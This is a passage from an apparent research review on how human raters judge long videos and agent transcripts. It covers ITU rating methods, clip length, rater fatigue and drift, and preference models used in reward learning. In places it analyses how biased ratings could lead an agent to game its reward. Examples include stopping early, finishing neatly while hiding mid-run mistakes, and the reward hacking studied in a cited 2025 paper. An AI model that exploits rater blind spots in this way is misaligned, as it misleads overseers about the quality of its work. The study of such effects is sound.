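Side-by-side presentation avoids the wait between clips but divides the viewer's attention, a drawback that Pinson and Wolf raised but did not test. ITU has a side-by-side method in which viewers move a slider to rate how faithful a copy is to the original. Both pictures show the same scene at the same moment, and viewers know which is the original, so they can check a detail with a glance. With two different generated videos, viewers have to stop following one story to look at the other. They can compare the videos moment by moment, but they still have to remember both beginnings when they give an overall verdict.

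Letting people replay clips means they rely less on memory, but rating takes longer. In a method called SAMVIQ, people can play several versions of a scene as often as they like, in any order, and adjust their scores as they go. This took 29 seconds per clip in Tominaga and colleagues' experiment. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences cites a finding that 15 people using SAMVIQ are as precise as more than 22 using absolute rating. Together, these results imply that the same precision takes a little over seven minutes of total rating time per clip with SAMVIQ and about four and a half with absolute rating. Replay makes each person's ratings more precise, but a laboratory that can easily hire more people may do better without it.

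Replay could be more useful for transcripts than for videos, because a reader can return to a line in a few seconds, while a viewer often has to search for the right moment. These experiments did not test that.

ITU's rules on these formats are in P.910, its standard for streaming and mobile video. The new edition, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), was approved on 29 July 2026 and is in force, but so far only people with an ITU member's account can read it. ITU's page on the revision summarises the standard's scope but lists no changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice on long sequences is different.

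The 2023 edition of ITU-T P.910 has been superseded but is still free to download. P.910 had by then absorbed two related standards (Pinson, 2025, *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913*). The 2023 table of contents lists SAMVIQ and every protocol in the table above except the double-stimulus quality scale, which remains in the television standard. It also lists side-by-side presentation as an acceptable change to the methods and a "watch again" option as a controversial one. A standard for written material may eventually follow, since ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026) lists a new project on how people should evaluate text quality.

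### How short can a clip be?

Shorter clips would ease the memory problem. The ITU says that making clips longer than 10 seconds does not help people grade them against a reference, and Mercer Moss and colleagues tested how much shorter than 10 seconds clips can be in a laboratory study. They took four scenes and damaged each in five ways, four with compression and one with blur. Twenty-four students compared the damaged versions with the originals on the double-stimulus quality scale, at lengths of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The researchers measured accuracy by the size of the difference that students reported between the original and the damaged version.

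Mercer Moss and colleagues found that accuracy rose as clips lengthened from 1.5 to 7 seconds, then dipped slightly at 10. Accuracy was significantly lower at 1.5 seconds than at 5, 7 or 10, and did not differ significantly among those three lengths. Length mattered less when the damage was very obvious or almost invisible. When asked for the shortest length they felt confident judging, 12 people said 5 seconds, 8 said 3 seconds and nobody said 10. The researchers recommended 5-second clips. Judging a pair then takes 15 seconds, including 5 seconds to vote, instead of the 25 needed with 10-second clips.

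The evidence for a lower limit is fairly weak. The differences were very small, their p-values were between 0.024 and 0.036, and the correction for testing many pairs of lengths was lenient. None would be significant at a stricter threshold of 0.005, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the ten possible pairs. So the 1.5-second robot clips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 were not necessarily too short, especially as a robot falling over is much easier to see than mild compression. Another problem with very short clips is that viewers may not perceive brief faults near either end as faults. *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) therefore advises against placing such faults in the first or last second, which together cover the whole of a 1.5-second clip.

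Mercer Moss and colleagues limited their advice to the double-stimulus scale and to scenes that stay much the same throughout. They had chosen scenes without cuts so that shortening a clip would remove little information. The exception was a scene in which the camera zooms out from some bottles and then stops. Accuracy for this scene rose steeply between the 7-second and 10-second versions, probably because the longer one ended with a still picture and readable text, where damage is easier to see. So even when people are judging compression, the clip length they need can depend on when the damage becomes easy to see.

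This matters much more for faults of story, plan or consistency. Compression damage is often visible in a single second of video, but a rater has to see two moments to notice an inconsistency. Suppose a character in a one-minute video walks off in a red coat at 20 seconds and returns in a blue one at 40 seconds. No 5-second clip includes both moments, and a 30-second clip cut at random has only a one-in-three chance of including them. The same problem arises when an agent deletes a file at step 40 and needs it at step 80. To show such faults, a clip has to be at least as long as the gap between the related moments, which nobody knows in advance.

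Longer clips may also get higher ratings. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with absolute ratings, in which people scored videos of 60, 120 and 240 seconds higher than videos of 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Length made no significant difference within either group. The experimenters thought that people watching longer videos became absorbed in the content and less critical of the picture. If so, raters who watch a whole video for its story may judge its picture quality poorly, and it would make sense to collect those judgments separately, on clips of about 5 seconds.

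## How long can a person judge before the ratings get worse?

ITU limits a session to half an hour, which is enough time for 150 absolute ratings at 12 seconds each. If an agent run takes 20 minutes to read, a person can rate only one per session, and the five practice items that ITU recommends would take an hour and forty minutes before any score counted.

Anyone who collects judgments of long outputs therefore can't strictly follow the half-hour limit. Knowing the basis for the limit would help, but ITU doesn't cite an experiment for it. ITU also allows slider tests to last up to an hour. The 2023 edition of ITU's P.910 sets separate session and break rules for short and long items.

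Raters can lose concentration within one long item, tire over a session, or change their standards over several weeks. These problems need different remedies. A break may help someone who has been reading for an hour, but it won't reverse a change in their standards since last month.

### Ninety minutes in the laboratory

Schatz, Egger and Masuch (2012), in *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability*, reported three laboratory studies in which people rated quality in a mix of audio, video and web tasks. The researchers measured fatigue with a questionnaire, blink rate and electrocardiograms. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed measurable signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable. The researchers recommended keeping similar tests within 90 minutes.

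This suggests that ITU's half-hour limit is cautious. It also means that raters can be tired without rating badly, so asking them how tired they feel is a poor test of their work. But the ratings had not got worse by 90 minutes, so this result doesn't show when they would have. The variety of tasks may also have helped participants stay alert, and a rater who compares similar agent runs all afternoon has less variety and a harder job.

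Ratings can also drift while staying consistent. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* describes a long test in which people rated computer-generated environmental sounds. Their scores showed a small but statistically significant rise towards the end, and a test of wind noise in cars showed a similar effect. The researchers hypothesize that listeners got used to the flaws in the sounds. If that's right, playing a flawless recording halfway through might help more than a rest.

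A drift that raises every score equally would do little harm in a preference comparison, because the rater judges both outputs at about the same point in the session. But getting used to a flaw, such as flicker, will bias the comparison if only one of the two videos has it, because the rater will judge that video too leniently.

We can learn little about fatigue within a single long item from tests with short clips. Someone rating 10-second clips gets a short pause after each one, and a lapse of attention spoils one score out of many. A 20-minute transcript has no such pauses, and a reader whose attention lapses for one minute could miss the step at which the agent deleted a file. The closest evidence so far is the small streaming pilot in which participants lost interest partway through each video, so we don't know how large the problem is for half-hour transcripts.

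### Ten sessions over weeks or months

In *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*, Pérez, Janowski and colleagues (2021) asked 27 people to rate the same 110 clips ten times, preferably on different days. Twenty people finished, taking between 12 days and 8 months. Each clip lasted 4 seconds, so a session contained just over seven minutes of video and probably didn't exhaust anyone. Participants' reports of tiredness barely changed over the ten sessions.

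The participants' ratings became slightly harsher over ten sessions. Pérez and colleagues drew random groups of four participants and compared their scores with the other participants' first-session scores. The groups' average matched that baseline in the first session but was 0.09 of a grade lower over all ten. The reported averages imply that scores in the last three sessions were about 0.14 of a grade lower, which is much smaller than the half-grade recency effect in television tests.

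Some participants changed much more. One went from 0.1 of a grade above the baseline to 0.6 below it. One such person has little effect on the average of a panel of 20, but in preference collection that person may be the only judge of hundreds of pairs.

Even at the tenth session, every participant gave at least 10% of the clips a different score from the time before. So a rater who sometimes contradicts an earlier answer isn't necessarily tired, and a test for fatigue has to measure whether contradictions increase.

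Scores rose during the long listening tests but fell over these repeated video sessions. Pérez and colleagues didn't know why their participants became harsher, but noted that people seem to grow more critical when they see the same videos repeatedly. Preference raters mostly see new material, so their judgments may not drift in the same direction. A laboratory therefore can't add a fixed correction for each week of work.

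### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of drift in labelling for machine learning. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round of 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May. The labelling software recorded the time of every answer.

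Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and more than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The study's version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, which is 20% here. These values therefore mean that pairs of raters gave the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last. Ordinary kappa would be lower, because most of the tweets were negative or neutral. For the last batch, ordinary kappa would be about 0.48 if the batch had the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

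The raters also became more likely to give consecutive tweets the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two of the three raters and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, in which a rater stops thinking about each tweet.

Run lengths also depend on how common each label is, however. If a careful rater uses label $i$ for a share $p_i$ of the tweets, and the tweets come in random order, the average run length is about

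$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

With the final proportions in this collection (roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral), the formula gives an average run length of 1.6. If a later batch had 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would rise to 1.85 even if no rater lost concentration. The longer runs may be a sign that raters were on autopilot, but to show this, one would have to compare each rater's average run length with the value expected from that rater's own mix of labels.

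Speed did not explain the disagreements. The typical time between answers fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of this drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. The times were also nearly the same whether or not the raters agreed on a tweet.

The best predictor was how far apart in time the three raters had labelled a tweet:

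| Time between the first and last rater | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement may be higher at short gaps for reasons other than the timing, so the table doesn't establish that raters should work at the same time. The early batches had both the shortest gaps and the highest agreement, so the table partly reflects the difference between early and late work. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may also be in the same room, where they could discuss a hard case even though the software hides their answers.

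Tiredness from long sessions probably did not cause the decline. At 9 seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes about an hour and a quarter, and the raters spread the last batch over a month. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of the semester. The students were probably distracted, and a limit on session length would not have helped.

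### When tiredness has a direction

Reward learning can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Suppose an agent run that is long but thorough is slightly better than a short one, and rested raters prefer it 55% of the time. If raters are tired for 40% of their answers and choose at random when tired, the long run still wins

$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 53\%$$

of the comparisons. The reward function gives it a smaller advantage than it deserves, but puts the two runs in the right order.

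Now suppose that tired raters lean towards the short run because they can see more quickly that it worked, and choose the long one only 35% of the time. The long run then wins

$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 47\%$$

and the reward function puts the short run first. More answers collected in the same way would only make it more certain of the wrong order. Since the usual formula adds up the rewards of all steps, it can reproduce this dislike of length by making every step worth a little less, so the agent learns to stop early.

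These numbers are invented, and the tired rater's bias could go the other way. Someone too tired to check an argument might be impressed by its length. Either bias would be hard to avoid, because long outputs tire raters more.

The effect of tiredness on the ratings depends on the kind of bias it causes. If tired raters tend to click on the left-hand output, the software can show each output on the left in half of the comparisons, which turns the bias into random noise. Randomising can't do this for a bias related to an output's length or to where a fault occurs in it, because these are properties of the output itself. If tired raters skim the middle of a transcript and read the end, for example, an agent can earn a higher reward by finishing neatly than by avoiding mistakes halfway through.

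Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how such a bias passes through each stage of training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward learning with language models.) Their main concern is distress, for example in people who compare responses to messages about abuse or self-harm, but the mathematics applies equally to tiredness. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a rater in a normal state prefers one response, $f$ the share of answers given in an altered state, and $\delta$ the change in probability in that state. The average preference $\bar p$ and the resulting error in the reward gap, $\Delta r$, are

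$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta, \qquad \Delta r = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If a fifth of the answers come from raters in an altered state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one response, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap is wrong by 0.12. Training can magnify this error. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model, and a reward error of $\Delta r$ then multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of giving the favoured response by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. An error of 0.12 raises those odds by 13% when $\lambda$ is 1, and more than triples them under a weaker penalty of 0.1.

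Hiring more people from the same company may also help less than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be four to five times too narrow. Shared conditions make the average bias harder to estimate, but not larger.

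The paper proposes a hypothesis, five predictions and a method of auditing language models, but it contains no human data, and all of its values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrations. The evidence that raters work under strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and it isn't clear how far it applies to people who compare ordinary responses. The planned pilot would measure whether models are unusually quick to validate people in distress. It could check that the measurements work, but even a positive result could not show that the raters' state caused this behavior. Showing that would require records of individual raters over time or a controlled experiment.

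*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) used simulated raters to test software that assigns work according to raters' mood and fatigue. The software reduced errors, but the simulation assumed that fatigue made raters' performance 2% or 4% worse, so simulations like this can't show how soon or how much real raters' judgments get worse.

### How to catch a tired rater

Developers usually check a reward function by testing whether it predicts answers it wasn't trained on, but this check would miss bias from fatigue if the same tired people gave those answers. Developers also have to look at how each rater's answers change over time. This is much easier when the items are in random order, because the early and late items are then equally good on average and any steady trend probably comes from the rater. Reward learning often breaks this condition because the model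 producing the items improves as the work goes on.

**Repeating items** is the most direct way to test whether ratings get worse. If people contradict themselves more often late in a session than early, their judgment has become less reliable. ITU suggests repeating some clips from session to session to check whether viewers rate consistently, and Pinson and Janowski, in *AGH/NTIA*, built a video test around clips that each viewer rated three or six times.

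Measuring fatigue with repeated comparisons takes longer when the items are longer. If fresh raters contradict themselves on 20% of repeats and tired ones on 30%, a lab needs about 290 repeats early in sessions and 290 late to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 4 seconds per judgment, as with the 2017 robot clips, the repeats take 39 minutes. At 20 minutes per judgment, they take 193 hours, so the lab would have to pool results from many raters and could say little about any one of them. People may also remember a transcript they spent 20 minutes on and repeat their old verdict without rereading it.

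Items with known scores can mislead if they differ from the rest. Pérez and colleagues mixed ten sports clips from an earlier test with 100 clips of the Everglades, to use the sports clips to correct for each person's harshness, but the correction made the results worse. Compared with the original test, participants scored the sports clips 0.35 of a grade higher and the Everglades clips 0.09 lower. Even with 15 clips drawn at random from the session, a person's harshness could be estimated only to within about 0.2 of a grade, more than the average drift over ten sessions.

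**Run lengths**, the number of times in a row a rater gives the same answer, take no extra work to collect and are more useful for preference comparisons than for judging tweets. If the software assigns outputs to the left and right at random, a careful rater should choose each side about half of the time, and the average run should be close to 2. A rater who keeps choosing the left has probably stopped reading. But someone who judges three pairs of agent runs a day will take weeks to give enough answers for this check to work.

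**Response times** are harder to interpret. In *Listening-Time Relationships in a Subjective Speech Quality Experiment* (Voran, 2006), people could vote as soon as they had decided, and they tended to listen longer before approving a recording than before rejecting it. A series of quick answers may therefore mean only that the recordings were bad. Among the Setswana raters, speed was unrelated to agreement. A minimum time is still useful for long transcripts, because nobody can properly read a 20-minute transcript in two minutes.

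**Agreement by position in the session** compares how often raters agree on items they saw early with how often they agree on items they saw late. This reveals random errors but can miss errors that raters share, which are more harmful. If everyone starts to prefer short outputs when tired, agreement may even go up.

ITU's screening rule for tests with one score per clip has a similar gap. Like the rule for slider tests, it counts a viewer's unusually high scores ($P$) and unusually low ones ($Q$). If the viewer gave $L$ scores in all, the laboratory drops them when both

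$$\frac{P+Q}{L} > 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|P-Q|}{P+Q} < 0.3$$

The rule removes a viewer with six high and six low outliers among 100 scores, but keeps one with two high and ten low, because it treats mostly low outliers as a sign of a harsh personal standard. It could therefore keep someone who became much harsher in the last third of the session. It also cannot detect a change that the whole panel shares.

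To find out whether tired raters favour short outputs, developers can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $t$ be the time since the session began, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ the lengths of the two outputs:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[R(A)-R(B)+\gamma\, t\,(L_A-L_B)\right]}}$$

The difference in $R$ can include a preference for brevity that raters have from the start of a session. If the order of the pairs is random, $\gamma$ measures how that preference changes during a session, and a negative value means that raters increasingly choose the shorter output. Estimating $\gamma$ requires only timestamps, rater identities and output lengths, but it requires them from many sessions, because a change of a few percentage points is hard to distinguish from random variation.

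Fatigue is harder to measure when raters choose their own hours, because the people still working after three hours may be the ones who tire least. Assigning the schedules avoids this problem. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* compared 72 people who scored recorded answers to a spoken English test under four schedules. The schedules differed in the total scoring time in a day and the time spent on one task without a break. A company that collects preferences could use the same design to learn whether its raters need a shorter day or just more breaks.

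## Do the preference models used in reward learning match how people judge sequences?

Suppose two agent runs each contain one mistake. In run A the mistake comes early and is worth −2, and in run B it comes late and is worth −1. The equal-weight sums are −2 for A and −1 for B, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a rater prefers A with probability 0.27. But a rater whose memory fades according to Hamberg and de Ridder's exponential rule gives the early part of a one-minute run a weight of 0.05 and the late part a weight of 0.35. For this rater A scores −0.10 and B scores −0.35, so the probability of preferring A, the worse run, rises to 0.56.

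The reversal is stronger than it looks from the probability of 0.56. The forgetful rater's weights add up to 1 over the whole run, while the usual sum gives every moment a weight of 1. The forgetful rater's scores are therefore all smaller, which makes the choices look more random. If we multiply the weights by six, so that the average ten-second part has a weight of 1, the probability rises to 0.82.

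### What the reward function learns from such answers

Comparing A with B determines only the difference in value between the two mistakes. Adding a flawless run that scores 0 makes it possible to find the value of each. With the original weights, the rater prefers the flawless run to A 52% of the time and to B 59% of the time. A reward function that adds up steps equally can reproduce all three probabilities by assigning −0.10 to A's mistake and −0.35 to B's. Because the fit is perfect, developers would find nothing wrong if they checked it against more answers from the same rater.

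An agent trained on these rewards will make three early mistakes to avoid one late one, because the three early mistakes reduce its reward by a total of 0.30 and the late one would reduce it by 0.35. By the true values, the agent loses 6 to avoid losing 1.

The size of this effect depends on whether each kind of mistake tends to occur at the same point in a run. Suppose each kind occurs early in half of the runs and late in the other half, and the reward function can detect the mistake but not when it happened. If raters compare these runs with flawless ones, the fitted values for the two mistakes are about −0.39 and −0.20, close to the correct ratio of two to one. But many mistakes do tend to occur at a particular point. For example, an agent misreads its instructions near the beginning and writes a misleading summary at the end, so a rater's recency effect would make the summary look like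 the more serious problem.

### Simulated raters with a recency weight

Some researchers have built this kind of rater into their tests. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reward learning, replaced people with programs that know the true reward and have one flaw each. One program gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, for example. Another, the "myopic" rater, scores a segment of $H$ steps by

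$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

so a step's weight halves with every 6.6 steps between it and the end. In a 50-step clip, the first step has 0.6% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They found that both algorithms often performed poorly with raters who gave wrong answers at random, and called for methods that handle corrupted labels better. *RIME* (2024) proposes such a method and uses the same simulated raters, including the myopic one.

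The value of 0.9 is an assumption about people rather than a measurement. In a simulator that runs at 20 steps a second, it halves a moment's weight every third of a second, whereas the halving took 18 seconds for Hamberg and de Ridder's viewers. An algorithm that works with the myopic rater therefore tolerates one steep form of recency, but it may not handle the form people have. The myopic rater also gives no extra weight to the worst moment, which strongly affected viewers' judgments in the television experiments.

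### Learning the weights from the answers

Kim and colleagues avoided choosing the weights in advance. Their Preference Transformer, a neural network of the type behind language models, learns them from the raters' choices. It scores a segment by

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t(\sigma)\, \hat r_t(\sigma_{1:t})$$

where $\sigma_{1:t}$ is the part of the segment up to step $t$. The reward for a step can therefore depend on everything that came before it, and the weight can depend on the whole segment, including what came later. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. If half of the weight went to the worst step and half to the last, the formula would be the peak-end rule.

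The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves, which usually took ten minutes or less. They then trained agents on the fitted reward functions and, for reference, on the benchmark's own reward. The scores below are averages over four tasks in each group. For the maze and walking tasks, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates.

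| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Equal-weight sum | Equal-weight sum with history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The Preference Transformer's gain over the equal-weight sum is large in the maze. In hopping and walking, the gain comes mostly from one task, where the equal-weight sum scored 12 and the Preference Transformer scored 85. On the other three hopping and walking tasks, they averaged 79 and 83.

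The Preference Transformer's advantage may come only partly, if at all, from weighting moments as people do. In two example runs from the maze, the weights did spike at events a person would notice, such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over. But the network also did well with simulated raters that added up rewards with equal weight, so at least some of its advantage must have another source. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history produces rewards that are easier to learn from. The comparison with the other history-based model doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because that model uses a different type of network.

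History matters for some tasks. With 300 comparisons, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. Training with a reward function that used only the current step failed, because such a function can't count rotations.

The agent trains only on the rewards $\hat r_t$, not the weights. Leaving out the weights is good if they reflect the limits of a rater's memory, which the agent should not inherit, but bad if raters gave a moment extra weight because it was more important. The data may not cleanly separate the weights from the rewards, since a history-dependent reward can itself grow towards the end of a segment.

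### Judging a segment by where it leads

People have reasons besides memory to care about an ending. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car heading towards a brick wall at high speed. In one clip, the car is undamaged but about to crash. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards favours the first clip because it contains no damage, but most people would probably choose the second.

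They proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and let $s_0$ and $s_T$ be the first and last states of the segment. If every action has a certain result, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed reward. The rater tends to prefer the segment with less regret.

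For example, suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it arrives and is 5 steps from its destination, so $V^*(s_0) = -5$. If it drives two steps towards the destination, it has lost 2 points and will lose 3 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it drives two steps away, it has also lost 2 points but will lose 7 more, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The equal-weight sum is the same for both segments, but the regret model predicts that a rater prefers the first 98% of the time.

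To test this on people, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a dollar or two per step. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

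Among pairs with the same difference in reward between the two segments, people still tended to choose the segment whose final state was a greater improvement on its starting state (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). So their choices depended on more than the rewards earned within the segments.

The regret model also predicted choices better overall, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the equal-weight sum and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the sum and 50% for a guess. Both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

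With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal delivery agent more often than the summed-reward model did. With much larger sets, both models produced one. The summed-reward model did so only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve its results. Without this batch, it produced agents that did worse than ones that moved at random.

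Part of the problem was that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the sum's predictions when the segments have equal lengths, but it can change what the agent should do. If the van earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best plan is to never arrive. The same ambiguity affects any agent that decides when its task is finished. The regret model avoids this ambiguity because a change in the best plan also changes which segments have low regret.

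The regret model assumes that raters recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made this difficult by designing a game in which bad moves were obvious but the best route usually wasn't, and the model still predicted better. A long software repair is even harder, because a rater who doesn't know whether a code change was wise can't judge how far it falls short of the best one.

### When the rater is wrong about what comes next

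A rater may also have mistaken beliefs about the future. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a map. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the map on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer to see it move left. A program that uses the regret model with the true map would infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

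Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the rater's own estimate of the future to the rewards inside the segment:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V(s_T)$$

The function $V$ does not have to be correct. The program learns $V$ and the reward $r$ from the same answers, so it can represent the mistaken belief about the map in $V$ rather than in $r$. Similarly, a chess player may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. An agent should learn that the player wants to win and thinks capturing the queen will help, not that capturing queens is the goal.

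The bootstrapped return also differs from regret in how it treats the starting state. A driver who inherits an imminent crash and escapes with a scrape has low regret, because regret accounts for the difficult start. The bootstrapped return depends only on what happened and where it led. If both segments start in the same state, the starting term cancels out, and the two models agree as long as the rater is right about the future. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, people compare robot clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. However, the reward model in that study still combines rewards step by step, and clips with the same start may not end in equally promising states.

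Marklund and Van Roy tested their model on two simulated people who had the same goal on a 5-by-5 grid but different beliefs about its walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both, even though their choices differed. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 choices between three-step segments, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was even slower when the researchers increased the value of the future relative to the rewards.

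Comparing only segments that end in the same state sped up learning, because the value of the final state, $V(s_T)$, then cancels out. This works well on a small grid, but two agent runs that each edit a dozen files will rarely end in exactly the same state.

The bootstrapped return is the safest of the three models if we don't know how people choose. If people only add up rewards, the program can learn that $V$ is zero everywhere, and the only loss is efficiency. If people also consider the future but the program assumes they only add up rewards, it can learn the wrong reward even from unlimited data. But the evidence for this is a mathematical argument and a simulation, and the human data come from the delivery game.

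Researchers have started to apply the same idea to language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people who judge part of a chain of reasoning imagine how it will continue and what the model could have written instead. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. These results are a reason to use the method, but it could work well even if raters don't think this way.

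### When people interrupt a robot

When people supervising a robot step in, the timing can show when they lost confidence in it. This timing is closer to a slider reading than to an overall verdict, because the supervisor doesn't have to remember a finished run. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects.

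Wang and Fitzgerald compared two accounts of how people judge a robot's behaviour before they intervene. In the steady-decline account, each moment seems worse than the one before until the person steps in. In the "peak-and-drop" account, inspired by the peak-end rule, the behaviour seems to improve up to some moment and then get worse. Each account turns a recording into a series of preference comparisons between neighbouring moments. A program then fits a value function to these comparisons, and for the peak-and-drop account it must also infer when the peak occurred.

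The steady-decline model did better on both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests. When the program inferred where the person wanted the object to go, the mismatch between its estimate and the true goal was 0.16 with steady decline and 0.24 with peak-and-drop, where 0 is a perfect match. When it predicted how soon the person would intervene, the typical error was 0.94 seconds with steady decline and 1.11 seconds with peak-and-drop. Shuffling the order of the fitted values worsened both models' predictions, so the order contained information.

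This doesn't refute the peak-end rule, which describes how people rate an experience after it is over, because nobody in this experiment gave such a rating. The peak-and-drop model was also at a disadvantage, because an error in locating the peak reverses some of its comparisons. The forecasting test may even favour steady decline by design, since a function that falls at every step until the intervention is nearly a countdown to it.

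What people did after stepping in was the best single source for inferring the goal. Comparing the corrected movement with the planned one, moment by moment, reduced the mismatch to 0.07. If this holds for software agents, a rater who stops a run and fixes it may tell a developer more about the intended result than one who only marks where it went wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the fitted values to train a robot, so it isn't known whether doing so would improve its behaviour.

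### A memory error or a sensible concern for the outcome?

A rater who gives the ending extra weight may have forgotten the beginning, or may think, quite sensibly, that the state in which a run leaves things is what matters. Both raters can give identical answers to a single comparison. They should behave differently across different kinds of material:

| What the rater judges | If the ending counts more because of memory | If it counts more because of what follows |
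|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | Late mistakes still count more | Order makes no difference if the mistakes have the same consequences |
| Segments cut at random | The last moments count more, whatever state they lead to | The final state counts, so an early mistake matters if its damage is still there |
| Segments the rater can replay | The extra weight shrinks | The extra weight stays, or grows as the rater understands the final state better |

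If two complete runs start in the same state and both really end, nothing of value comes afterwards, so the terms for the future disappear from the regret formula. The regret model then makes the same predictions as the equal-weight sum, and any extra weight that raters still give to late mistakes must have another cause.

Picture damage in the first or last ten seconds of a film has no consequences for the rest, so foresight can't explain the half-grade difference that Aldridge and colleagues found in 1995. The difference disappeared when viewers rated continuously, which also suggests that it came from memory. Fredrickson's study of new acquaintances is even harder to explain by concern for the future, because the final conversation mattered only to people who thought it was the last.

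A software repair is "complete" in a weaker sense, because people will use the program after the run ends, so a rater should care whether it works. The sum of rewards accounts for this correctly if the last step's reward includes the value of the final state and the reward function distinguishes a working program from a broken one.

People may also like things to end well, which fits neither column. A viewer who remembers every scene of a generated film can still prefer the version with a weak opening and a strong finish to the reverse. This preference would remain with both complete runs and replay, and there is no obvious reason to correct it. For videos that people watch for pleasure, an order effect in complete runs therefore does not by itself show that the raters made an error.

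Concern for the future should influence judgments most when segments are cut at random, since those segments stop mid-action. The delivery game is the best evidence that people do consider the future. Its segments fit on a small map, so participants had little to forget, yet the value of the final state still affected their choices. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, but Marklund and Van Roy point out that the fitted reward functions still seemed to include rewards the raters expected to come later.

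*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences between whole trajectories, partly to avoid errors from a wrong preference model. Comparing whole trajectories removes most of the need to guess what happens next, but it also gives raters the longest possible sequence to remember. The study used a simulated Bradley–Terry rater with perfect memory, so its results can't show whether guessing or remembering is the worse problem for people.

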